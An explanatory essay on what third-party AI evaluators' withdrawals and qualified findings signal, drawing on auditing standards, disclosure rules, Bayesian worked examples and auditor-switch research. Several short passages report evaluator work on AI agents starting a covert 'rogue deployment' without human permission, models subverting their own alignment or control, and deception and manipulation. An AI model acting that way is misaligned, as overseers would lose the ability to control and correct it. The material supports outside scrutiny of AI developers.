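# What third-party AI evaluators' withdrawals and qualified findings can signal

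## What auditors and AI evaluators do, and how their work can end

External AI evaluators test other companies' models or check those companies' safety claims. They focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and on the few developers that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Sometimes an evaluator qualifies its findings, reports that it could not reach a conclusion, or stops working with the developer. People outside the company then have to judge how significant that is.

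Like AI evaluators, company auditors examine private records on behalf of people who cannot see them, and they sometimes qualify their findings or leave. Auditors have been doing this for much longer. They have standard terms for each outcome, American law requires listed companies to disclose an auditor's exit, and researchers have decades of cases to study. AI evaluation has very little of this so far.

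### The audit and its four opinions

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, which show what it owns and owes, what it earned and where its cash went. In an audit, an independent accounting firm checks those statements against evidence and gives an opinion on them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the audit rules for companies listed in the United States. Under its *AS 3101*, the standard for a report without reservations, the auditor examines a sample of the evidence and seeks reasonable assurance that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. "Material" roughly means important to a reasonable person who relies on the accounts. The auditor addresses its report to the shareholders and the board, but lenders, suppliers and prospective investors also rely on it.

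Northmoor Tools, an invented company, makes garden machinery. Its accounts show assets of $200 million, including $60 million of unsold stock, and a profit of $12 million. The auditor watches the stock count, writes to customers to confirm what they owe, reads the leases and loan agreements, and finds nothing materially wrong. It concludes that the accounts present Northmoor's position fairly in all material respects and issues an unmodified opinion ("unqualified" under American standards).

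Now suppose Northmoor has left $15 million of lease obligations off its balance sheet and its managers refuse to add them. The error is material but confined to the leases, and a reader who knows about it can correct for it. The auditor gives a qualified opinion that the accounts are fair except for the leases. PCAOB's *AS 3105*, the standard for reports that depart from the unmodified form, requires the word "except" or "exception" and rules out "subject to" as too weak. The auditor must also give all its substantive reasons and, where practicable, the size of the effect.

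Missing evidence can also lead to a qualified opinion. Say Northmoor owns a $10 million stake in a foreign distributor whose audited accounts never arrive. The auditor has no grounds for saying the $10 million is wrong, but could not check it. Its opinion then makes an exception for any adjustments that the missing evidence might have shown to be necessary. The standard does not allow an exception for "the limitation on our scope", because the reader needs to know which figures are in doubt.

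An auditor gives an adverse opinion when the accounts are wrong as a whole. Northmoor might value its factories at an appraiser's estimate instead of cost, include extra overheads in the value of its stock and leave out deferred taxes, so that its assets, debts and profit are all misstated. No single "except for" could cover all these errors, so the auditor states that the accounts do not present the company's position fairly.

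An auditor issues a disclaimer of opinion when it cannot get enough evidence to form one. If Northmoor never counted its stock, and its records offer no other way to check the $60 million, the auditor may be unable to form a view of the accounts. It then states that it is giving no opinion and explains why. Two of the PCAOB's rules on disclaimers matter a good deal for AI. An auditor that has concluded the accounts are materially wrong must report what it found instead of disclaiming. And when the company itself imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim, even if the rest of the evidence looks good.

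A going-concern warning is a paragraph that an auditor can add to a report alongside one of these four opinions. Suppose Northmoor's accounts are correct, but a $50 million loan falls due in eight months and no bank will renew it. The auditor has substantial doubt that the company can stay in business over roughly the next year, and adds a paragraph to say so. Under the PCAOB's rules, that paragraph does not change the opinion, so the usual result is an unmodified opinion with a warning attached. Much academic research nevertheless counts such a report as a modified opinion. Readers of a claim about what "modified opinions" predict should therefore check how many of them were going-concern warnings, which concern a company's survival and need not imply any fault in its accounts.

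Most American audit reports also describe at least one "critical audit matter", a part of the audit that called for especially hard judgement. These notes are routine and don't mean that the auditor has reservations.

### Resignation, dismissal and declining reappointment

An auditor resigns when it ends an engagement that is under way. It declines to stand for reappointment when it lets the current engagement run out and does not offer itself for the next one. The auditor chooses to withdraw in both cases, whereas in a dismissal the company chooses to end the engagement or not renew it. PCAOB's *Form 3 Reportable Events* uses the same three categories, and the law firm Cooley, in its *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, tells companies to use those exact terms in their filings rather than vaguer ones.

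Northmoor's auditor resigns if it quits halfway through the stock count, and is dismissed if the board replaces it with a cheaper firm. In practice the distinction is often less clear, since an auditor that expects to lose the job can resign first, and a company can make staying unattractive. The label shows who formally acted, but not why. The law firm Perkins Coie lists reasons ranging from an irreconcilable disagreement to a wish to preserve the appearance of independence.

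Some audits end for reasons unrelated to the company being audited. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, sanctioned the audit firm BF Borgers in 2024, many of its clients faced a change of auditor because of the firm's own problems. In a statement, SEC staff (2024) reminded them to file a public notice within four business days of the firm's resignation or dismissal. Cooley also advises companies to ask the departing auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with their account of events, and to file that letter with the notice so that readers can compare the two accounts.

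Auditors also use "withdraw" to mean taking back a report they have already issued, which they can do while remaining the client's auditor.

### What external AI evaluators do

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts outside assessments by whether they are meant to confirm the developer's own testing, test the same claims by other methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Knowing what the evaluator examined helps more in interpreting a result than knowing the assessment's purpose.

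In a capability test before release, the evaluator gets early access to the model, often only through the interface that ordinary customers' software uses, and sets it tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. The tasks were meant to give a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but they did not because METR had too few hard ones ready. A test can therefore be inconclusive without anyone obstructing the evaluator. METR still judged, from all the evidence it had, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

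Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before launch. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally.

The second kind of work is reviewing the argument in a developer's own risk report. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that report and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its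 own tests, and would probably have disagreed without it.

In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A periodic assessment of a whole company comes closest to an audit. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust. METR designed the assessment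 to recur on a schedule, whatever models the companies release.

### The main evaluators in late 2026

Since September 2026, the most ambitious work has been called embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's, observe models during training and question the staff. The consultancy Accenture is to do this at Anthropic through its AI business, Faculty, which will attack models to find their failures, test safeguards and assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends).

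In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. It also named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as another evaluator. METR first produced its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

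OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control.
- Transluce has six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its subject as OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
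- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) and plans a separate assessment of the company's monitoring.
- Goodfire, which specialises in reading the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

The four have different obligations to the public. Apollo has promised two reports that will include the questions it could not assess. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. The commentator Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. A missing report from Apollo would therefore be far more surprising than silence from Goodfire. The access is also narrower than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised; NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers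 worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) credit them in *Frontier AI Auditing* with finding safety problems that developers fixed before launch. Some work with government institutes has covered the model's written reasoning and the developer's internal documents as well as the model's answers.

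Evaluators can also work without the developer. METR marks several of its reports, including those on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, as having no company involvement. In those cases, there was no engagement for METR to withdraw from.

### Where the comparison with auditing breaks down

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as it stood in December 2025. They found that a few developers took part voluntarily, that assessments were one-off, and that contracts were confidential and written case by case. Developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any work that used non-public information. The embedded programmes have since given evaluators deeper access, and developers have pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but most of the contrast with auditing still holds.

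| | Audit of a US-listed company | AI evaluation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason it takes place | The law requires it | Usually the developer agrees to it |
| Terms of the work | Public professional standards | Private contract |
| Yardstick | Agreed accounting rules | No agreed pass mark |
| Frequency | Every year | Often once per model or project |
| Oversight of the auditor or evaluator | PCAOB and SEC | No dedicated regulator |
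| Form of the conclusion | Four standard opinions | Whatever wording the evaluator chooses |
| Notice when the work ends | Public filing within four business days | Depends on the contract |

The lack of a common pass mark probably causes readers the most trouble. Northmoor did not write the accounting rule that put its leases on the balance sheet, whereas Anthropic set the early warning threshold in METR's November review. Another developer could set a different threshold or describe its own in terms that can't be compared with Anthropic's. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, it acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

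Auditing is an imperfect model too. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in scandal, as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

### What an outsider may face

An evaluator withdraws when it ends an engagement with a developer or turns one down. If it announces the withdrawal, the public knows who acted but may not know why. If the developer ends the engagement, it is a dismissal, which is easy to confuse with a withdrawal when neither side explains what happened.

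More often, the evaluator stays and publishes a qualified finding, which is a conclusion with a stated reservation, disagreement or lack of evidence. METR's review of the February risk report is an example. A qualified finding at least gives readers a text to work from, even if it follows no standard form.

The hardest case to interpret is when an evaluator that tested a developer's earlier models is missing, without explanation, from the documents for the newest one. The evaluator may have withdrawn, been dropped by the developer, or been busy. It may also have done the work without being credited, since Brundage and colleagues note that developers sometimes use evaluators without naming them. A contract can also allow an engagement to end without the public learning that it ended or that it existed. METR offered the companies in its Frontier Risk Report this kind of exit at any point before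 they approved the use of their non-public information. The published report names four participants, and it could have looked the same if a fifth had started and left.

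## Working out how much a withdrawal should change your mind

An evaluator's withdrawal is evidence of a serious problem only if evaluators withdraw more often from developers with serious problems than from those without them. Readers can estimate how much a withdrawal should change their mind from three numbers: how likely a problem seemed beforehand, how often evaluators withdraw when there is one, and how often they withdraw when there isn't.

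### A worked example

In a hypothetical industry with 1,000 engagements, the developer has a serious hidden problem in 100 of them, such as a dangerous capability that it left out of its published safety claims. Evaluators withdraw from 30% of those 100 engagements and 5% of the other 900, and every withdrawal becomes public.

That makes 30 exits from troubled developers and 45 from sound ones. Since 30 of the 75 exits involve a serious problem, a reader who put the chance of one at 10% should raise it to 40% after hearing of an exit. The developer is still more likely to be sound, because sound engagements outnumber troubled ones nine to one and so produce most of the exits even at a low exit rate.

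In the other 925 engagements the evaluator stays, and 70 of those developers (about 7.6%) have a problem. A disclosure that no evaluator withdrew is therefore only mildly reassuring, because evaluators in this example stay with 70% of the developers that have a problem.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answers faster. It is the probability of an exit when there is a serious problem divided by the probability when there is none, which here is 30% divided by 5%, or 6. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so 1 to 9 becomes 6 to 9, which is 6 chances in 15, or 40%. For an evaluator that stays, the ratio is 70% divided by 95%, or about 0.74, so the odds fall a little. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, used this form of Bayes' theorem to define "neutral" news as a signal that is equally likely whatever the truth is, and so changes no reader's beliefs.

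Now suppose evaluators are short of staff and money, and so leave 20% of the sound engagements. There are still 30 exits from troubled developers, but 180 from sound ones. An exit now raises the probability of a problem only to 30 in 210, or about 14%. Exits have lost most of their value as a warning, even though evaluators leave troubled developers as often as before.

That calculation puts the chance of trouble slightly too low, because staff shortages would also make evaluators leave some troubled developers. If shortages end engagements with sound and troubled developers equally often, at the rate that raises exits from sound developers from 5% to 20%, evaluators leave about 41% of troubled developers. An exit then implies about a 19% chance that the developer is troubled, which is still less than half of the original 40%.

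AI evaluation has no record of withdrawals long enough to estimate rates from, so a reader has to guess the rates and check how much the conclusion depends on the guess. The likelihood ratios in this table are illustrative.

| Probability of a problem before the exit | After an exit with ratio 1.5 | After an exit with ratio 6 | After an exit with ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 11% | 29% |
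| 10% | 14% | 40% | 69% |
| 30% | 39% | 72% | 90% |

Two people can agree about what a withdrawal means and still reach very different conclusions, because one started with a probability of 2% and the other with 30%. It helps to argue about those starting probabilities separately from what the withdrawal means.

It also helps to define "a problem" before looking up the answer. If an evaluator leaves because the developer would not hand over documents, that is strong evidence that the developer restricts outside scrutiny. It is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, since a secretive company can have a harmless model. The two claims need separate likelihood ratios, but public argument about an exit tends to conflate them.

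### When exits are not announced

The 7.6% figure holds only if the reader knows that any exit would have become public. If exits never become public, the reader hears of none in any of the 1,000 engagements and should stay at 10%. When a developer's contracts forbid evaluators to reveal that they left, the absence of reported exits is therefore not evidence in the developer's favor.

Exits are harder to interpret when only some are announced. If a random half become public, little changes, because a public exit still means a 40% chance of a problem and silence means an 8.8% chance. But the public half is unlikely to be random. Suppose developers enforce confidentiality hardest when an exit would embarrass them, so that the public hears of 3 of the 30 exits from troubled developers and 36 of the 45 from sound ones. Only 3 of the 39 public exits, or 7.7%, then point to a problem, so hearing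 of one should make the reader slightly *less* worried than before.

The bias could also run the other way if evaluators let routine departures pass quietly and speak up only when something has alarmed them. If the public hears of 24 of the 30 exits from troubled developers and 9 of the 45 from sound ones, 73% of the exits it hears of are from troubled developers. How the news came out can therefore matter as much as the exit itself. It helps to know whether a rule or a contract forced the announcement and, if not, who chose to make it.

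### The unravelling argument

A well-known argument holds that secrecy of this kind should fail. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds anywhere from zero to 100 apples, they know that the seller has counted them, and the seller cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six. Because buyers will reason this way, the seller does best to state the true number.

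The same thing happens among several companies. Suppose evaluators have privately scored five developers' safety at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the best. If all five keep quiet, readers assume each scored the average, 3. The developers with a 4 and a 5 gain by publishing, so they do. The average among the rest falls to 2, so the developer with a 3 gains by publishing too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the developer with a 2 also publishes. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, and readers can infer that it scored worst.

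If voluntary disclosure worked for withdrawals, there would be little need for a rule requiring it. A developer whose evaluators had all completed their work would say so, the evaluators would confirm it, and readers would assume that any developer that did not say so had something to hide.

But Grossman was explicit that the argument works only if the seller's statements are true, checkable and nearly free to make, and if buyers know that the seller has the information. Milgrom, who proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, pointed out that one of these conditions is extreme, because buyers must in effect be able to verify the sentence "I have reported everything I know". Readers can check a published evaluation, but it is much harder for them to check that there was no other one.

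Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few of the salesman's many facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and buyers should assume that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. It is sensible to make the same assumption when a launch document quotes three sentences from a long outside evaluation.

The cost of publishing also matters, because a large enough cost can stop the unravelling. Suppose publishing costs each of the five developers the equivalent of 0.8 points, in lawyers' time and in secrets that competitors can use. The developer with a 2 would keep only 1.2 points of credit by publishing, so it stays silent alongside the developer with a 1 and gets 1.5. If the cost were 0.4, it would keep 1.6 and publish, and the unravelling would be complete. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows more generally that a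 positive cost need not prevent full disclosure, contrary to a common belief among accounting researchers.

They also let the cost vary by company and assumed that only the company knows its own. Some companies then publish bad news because doing so costs them little, or because hiding it would cost them more. When they fitted this model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found a substantial number of negative surprises, which a model with a single fixed cost would rule out. So a developer may publish an evaluator's reservations because the cost of publishing was low or the cost of being caught hiding them was high, and publication alone doesn't show unusual candour.

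The result is stricter when the private fact is the age of an observation. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) finds that any positive cost of certifying the age then rules out full disclosure. Holders of fresh observations certify them, and holders of sufficiently stale ones stay silent. A developer that cites an outside test without saying when it took place, or on which version of the model, likewise gives readers reason to suspect that the result is stale.

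### Why it fails when nobody knows there was anything to disclose

Grossman's last condition is that readers know the company has the information, and for AI evaluation this is the most damaging condition to lose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot be sure the manager has any such facts.

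Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter set out the argument clearly in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, for a manager who may or may not know how risky the company's future cash flows are. A manager who doesn't know cannot prove it. If investors believed that every manager who knew would speak, they would take silence to mean ignorance and value a silent company as an average one. Any manager with bad news would then do better by saying nothing, so the investors' belief would be wrong. Nor can everyone stay silent, because managers with good news would gain by speaking. As a result, managers whose news is good enough disclose it, while those with worse news stay silent and investors can't tell them apart from managers who don't know.

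The amount of cover depends on how many such companies there are. Suppose 100 developers each release a model, and 20 of the models have a serious fault. Sixty developers had an outside evaluation, which always finds a fault if there is one, and the other 40 had none. Faults are equally common in both groups, so 48 of the evaluated developers have good results and publish them, while 12 have bad results and withhold them. Readers see 52 silent developers. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter's formula for the chance that a silent party had nothing to disclose is

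*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *w*)

where *q* is the share with nothing to disclose and *w* is the share of the rest who withhold. Here that is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 77%.

A silent developer may still have a faulty model that no one evaluated. Eight of the 40 unevaluated models are faulty, as are all 12 models with withheld results. That makes 20 of the 52 silent developers, so silence raises the probability of a fault from 20% to 38%. If readers knew that all 100 developers had commissioned an evaluation, silence would make a fault certain. If only 10 had, silence would raise the probability to just 22%, and withholding a bad result would do a developer almost no harm.

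A public list of engagements would make an evaluator's silence much more informative, even if the findings stayed private. Without one, readers can't distinguish a quiet withdrawal from an engagement that never took place.

A confidentiality clause keeps a party silent, just as ignorance does. In its version of Dye's setting, *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) groups companies that are unable to disclose with companies that know nothing. An evaluator or developer bound by a confidentiality clause belongs in that group. Once such clauses are common, a reader can't tell whether a silent party chose not to disclose or signed away the right to do so years earlier.

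Real readers also tend to be less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold a private fact. Senders disclosed favourable facts, withheld unfavourable ones, and on average predicted the receivers' responses accurately. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld facts, at least when they got no repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of AI safety documents get hardly any such feedback, because they rarely learn what a missing evaluation would have contained, so they are probably not sceptical enough either.

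### What the previous opinion adds

Readers often know what an auditor or evaluator last concluded, and this can reverse the meaning of its departure. Teoh (1992), in *Auditor Independence, Dismissal Threats, and the Market Reaction to Auditor Switches*, modelled how investors should respond when a company changes its auditor, and found that the share-price reaction depends on the audit opinion before the switch. Some switches are good news for investors, while others are bad news even if switching is free and the auditor and company do not collude.

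In an invented example, 10 of 100 companies with unmodified opinions have a hidden problem. The managers of those 10 fear that the auditor is about to find it, and 4 of the companies change auditors. Of the 90 sound companies, 9 change for ordinary reasons such as price. In total, 13 companies switch and 4 of them have a problem, so a switch raises the probability of a problem from 10% to about 31%.

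Now suppose 100 companies have qualified opinions, which have already put readers on alert, and 60 of these companies really are in trouble. Their managers expect any honest auditor to reach the same conclusion, so only 6 switch. The other 40 are in better shape than the opinion suggests, and 12 of them switch because their managers are confident that a new auditor will see this. A switch therefore *lowers* the probability of trouble from 60% to 33%, or 6 in 18. That is almost the same probability as for the earlier group of switching companies, where the switch raised it.

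Ha also argues in *The information content of auditor switches* that a switch can reflect managers' confidence in the company's future, depending on the earlier audit opinion and the company's finances.

Teoh considered one kind of auditor that applies a mechanical rule to the evidence and another that knows an unfavourable opinion may get it dismissed. The threat of dismissal affects what readers should infer when an auditor stays. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have a serious problem, and their auditors discover it in every case. Half of those auditors give in to the threat, issue unmodified opinions and keep their clients, while the other half qualify their opinions and lose the work. Of the 950 companies with an unmodified opinion and no change of auditor, 50, or about 5%, have a serious problem. If no auditor gave in, none of the companies in that group would. A dismissal after a critical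 opinion is therefore partly evidence that the auditor resisted pressure, and a long, untroubled relationship is slightly weaker evidence of a sound company than it appears.

Both parts of this apply to AI, though the second applies less well. If a developer parts with its evaluator after a favourable report, readers have a new reason to worry. If it does so after a critical report, it might be confident that another evaluator will reach a fairer view. A listed company has to have its next accounts audited, so investors will find out whether that confidence was justified, but a developer can usually choose not to commission another evaluation. The charitable explanation therefore deserves weight only if a successor gets comparable access and publishes its findings. Even then, a favourable second report could come from opinion shopping, so the reader has to judge whether the new evaluator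 would have been willing to criticise.

### A checklist for reading an exit

Each of these questions is a way of estimating the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often you would see a given answer if something were seriously wrong than if nothing were.

1. Who ended the engagement? An evaluator that withdraws usually gives up money, access or both, which it is unlikely to do over a trifle. A dismissal is better evidence about what the developer wanted than about what the evaluator found. If neither side will say who acted, the reader should settle on something between the two.

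2. When did it end? *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* examined auditor changes from 2003 to 2014. It classed a change as planned if it fell between the audit report and the shareholders' meeting, and as abrupt otherwise. Abrupt changes had a stronger link with risk factors at the client, and were more often resignations. The equivalent in AI would be an exit halfway through testing, or just before a launch, compared with one after the final report. Since abrupt exits are so often resignations, a reader should not count the timing and the resignation as two separate warnings.

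3. What reason did they give? A vague reason is worth little, because people give it whether or not something is wrong. Official notices can be unhelpful too. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* looked at companies that changed auditors during the final phase of the audit. They were riskier than others, and more likely to correct published accounts or receive a going-concern warning in the new auditor's first year. Yet the study did not find that they disclosed more adverse events in their public filings. A specific reason that outsiders can check, and that both sides confirm, deserves far more weight.

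4. Who replaced the evaluator? A successor with similar skill, access and freedom to publish makes the exit less worrying. No successor, or one that reports only to the developer, makes it more so. The usual pattern matters here as well. After the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, many listed companies moved to smaller auditors, and *Market reaction to auditor switching* (2010) notes that investors' view of smaller firms as inferior substitutes then appears to have changed. A move that everyone is making is weak evidence about any one company.

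5. Which innocent explanation fits, and what else should be true if it is correct? An evaluator that is short of staff should be cutting back elsewhere. If it is leaving one developer and taking on two others, the explanation is in trouble. Planned rotation is another possibility. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses rotating evaluators and warns that it costs continuity, since newcomers must learn the developer's systems. Rotation is a good explanation if the schedule was public beforehand, and a poor one if it first appears in the statement announcing the exit. Transluce's assessment at OpenAI has a published length of six weeks, so its ending after six weeks would not be an exit at all. It would count as an evaluator that stayed, which under the invented rates in the first example takes a reader from 10% down to about 7.6%. If it ended after three, the reader should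 go back to the first question.

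## Using the evidence on auditor departures

Research on auditor departures can provide evidence about what a withdrawal signals, which in AI evaluation is still a matter of guesswork. American listed companies must announce every auditor's exit, so researchers can collect thousands of departures, sort them by type, and check what then happened to the company's share price and accounts. Anyone applying the results to AI evaluators needs to know what the announcements contain, because researchers can count only what the law requires someone to disclose.

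### The disclosure rules

An American company reports the exit on Form 8-K, the form for news that cannot wait for the next quarterly report. Item 4.01 of the form covers auditor changes, and Item 304 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules, sets out what the company must say. Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), the notice is due within four business days and has to give:

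- whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand again or lost the job, and when;
- whether the board or one of its committees recommended or approved the decision;
- whether the auditor's reports for the last two years included an adverse opinion, a disclaimer, a qualification or a going-concern warning;
- any disagreement in that period serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in its report, had the company not satisfied it;
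- any "reportable event" in the same period.

The definition of a disagreement includes disputes that were resolved to the auditor's satisfaction. If Northmoor's auditor had objected to the missing leases and the managers had then added them, Northmoor would still have to report the dispute when the auditor left. A dispute over the audit fee would not count, because an audit report would not mention it.

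A reportable event can occur without a disagreement between the company and its auditor. *Market reactions to disclosure of reportable events* (Whisenant, Sankaraguruswamy and Raghunandan, 2003) describes two main kinds: weaknesses in internal control, the checks a company uses to keep its records accurate, and doubts about whether the auditor can rely on the accounts or on what managers tell it. If the auditor warns Northmoor's board that nobody checks the stock records, and the board agrees, there is a reportable event but no disagreement. Cooley points out that a company must say so if it had no disagreements, but need not mention reportable events if there were none.

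If the departing auditor refuses to write the letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account of the departure, the company has to disclose the refusal. If the company later amends its account, it needs a new letter.

Until a rule change in the 1970s, a company that lost its auditor did not have to file until it hired a new one. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk*, a 2018 working paper, recounts the SEC's complaint that investors sometimes waited a long time to hear of significant disagreements. A company that no auditor wanted could delay filing the longest. The paper also explains that a company without a successor ready now files twice, once when the old auditor leaves and again when the new one arrives. These separate filings turned out to be useful to researchers.

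Section 519 of Britain's *Companies Act 2006* requires the auditor of a "public interest company", roughly a listed company, bank or insurer, to send the company a statement of its reasons whenever the auditor leaves. Auditors of other companies are exempt if they leave at the normal end of a term. They are also exempt if all their reasons are on a short list, which includes the company being wound up, and there is nothing about their departure that shareholders or creditors need to know.

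A resigning auditor sends the statement with its notice of resignation and simultaneously copies it to the audit regulator. The company then has 14 days to circulate it to everyone entitled to receive the accounts, or to ask a court for permission not to. The court can grant permission only if the auditor is using the statement to get "needless publicity for defamatory matter". Unless the court does so, the auditor also files a copy with the companies registrar, about four weeks after sending the statement. When an auditor leaves mid-term, the company usually has 28 days to give the regulator its own version of the reasons or endorse the auditor's. An auditor or company that breaks these rules commits a criminal offence.

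The older British rule left more to the auditor. According to the explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, the 1985 Act required a statement of circumstances only if the auditor thought there were relevant ones. In *Resignation or Abdication*, Dunn and Stewart (1999) studied 340 resignations and found that almost all the auditors had declared that they had nothing to report. Dunn and Stewart concluded from the new auditors' fees and how they reported that they had little confidence in their predecessors' declarations.

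### How an event study works

Most of the research measures how share prices moved when the news came out. Suppose Northmoor's shares usually move 1.5% for every 1% move in the market. Over the three days around its notice, the market falls 2% and Northmoor falls 7%. The market's fall accounts for 3 percentage points of Northmoor's, and the remaining 4-point fall is the abnormal return. Researchers call the total over several days a cumulative abnormal return.

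Northmoor's figure alone means little, because the company might have lost a big customer the same week. Averaging over many companies removes most of this noise. If ordinary news moves a typical share by 3% a day, the three-day figure for a single company will typically be off by about 5%, and the average for 100 unrelated companies by about half a percent.

The fall in a company's share price when its auditor leaves can be roughly converted into a change in how likely investors think a serious accounting problem is. If they think such a problem would reduce the company's value by 40%, a 2% fall means they now consider it about 5 percentage points more likely. This assumes that losing the auditor does no harm in itself. But a departure can delay the accounts and make it harder to borrow, so the conversion tends to overstate how suspicious investors have become.

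### What share prices did

Auditor resignations are worse news than auditor changes in general. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* summarises Wells and Loudder (1997) as finding that share prices fell after resignations but not after auditor changes as a whole. That makes sense if auditors rarely resign from a healthy client that pays its bills, while companies replace auditors for many routine reasons.

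The reasons given for an auditor's departure matter too. Whisenant and colleagues examined 1,264 American auditor changes from 1993 to 1996, of which 118 came with reportable events. When a company disclosed such an event, the abnormal return averaged −2.75% over three days and −5.53% over seven. The effect remained after they allowed for auditor resignations and disagreements. Investors reacted more to doubts about reliability than to weak controls. An auditor can work around weak controls by checking more of the records itself, but it has fewer ways to work around managers it can't believe.

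Beneish, Hopkins and colleagues (2005), in *Do auditor resignations reduce uncertainty about the quality of firms’ financial reporting?*, questioned whether an auditor's resignation gives investors any information when no reason is stated. They studied 109 resignations from 1994 to 1998. In about a quarter, the filing disclosed a disagreement over accounting or the adequacy of internal controls, and those companies had negative abnormal returns. The other resignations were unexplained, and Beneish and colleagues found that they had no effect on the share price.

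I would not treat that as proof that an unexplained resignation is harmless.

With about 80 companies and the noise assumed above, the average would typically be off by about 0.6%, so a real fall of 1% could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the result shows that investors distinguished explained exits from unexplained ones.

The same study found that when the media reported a resignation, shares rose in the auditor's other poorly performing clients in the same industry. Beneish and colleagues think many unexplained resignations come from periodic reviews in which an audit firm drops some of its riskier clients. Investors can therefore learn more from an auditor's decision to keep a weak client when they know the auditor has just considered dropping it.

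In *The market reaction to auditor resignations*, Dunn, Hillier and Marshall (1999) used daily prices and found that British shares fell on the date of the resignation letter, even though very few letters mentioned a problem. The size of the reaction was related to the size of the audit firm. They argue that giving up a listed client is costly for an auditor, so resigning is itself a signal. One plausible explanation for the difference from the American result is that nearly every British letter mentioned no problem, so such a letter could not reassure investors, who had only the resignation to go on. In America, some companies did disclose disputes, so investors could take mild comfort when a company disclosed none.

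Whether a successor was ready also made a difference. Lynch (2008), whose figures *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* reports, compared companies that announced the exit and the new auditor in one filing with companies that had to file twice. The single filings produced no significant abnormal return. The double filings produced these on the day of the first notice:

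| How the company described the exit | Abnormal return when it had no successor to name |
|---|---|
| Resignation | −2.86% |
| Auditor declined to stand again | −2.04% |
| Dismissal | −1.06% |
| All double filings | −2.28% |

Prices recovered only slightly when the company named its new auditor. Having no successor lined up suggests that the company had not planned the change, but it also leaves the company without an auditor, which is a problem even if the accounts are perfect. The figures do not show how much each of these affected prices.

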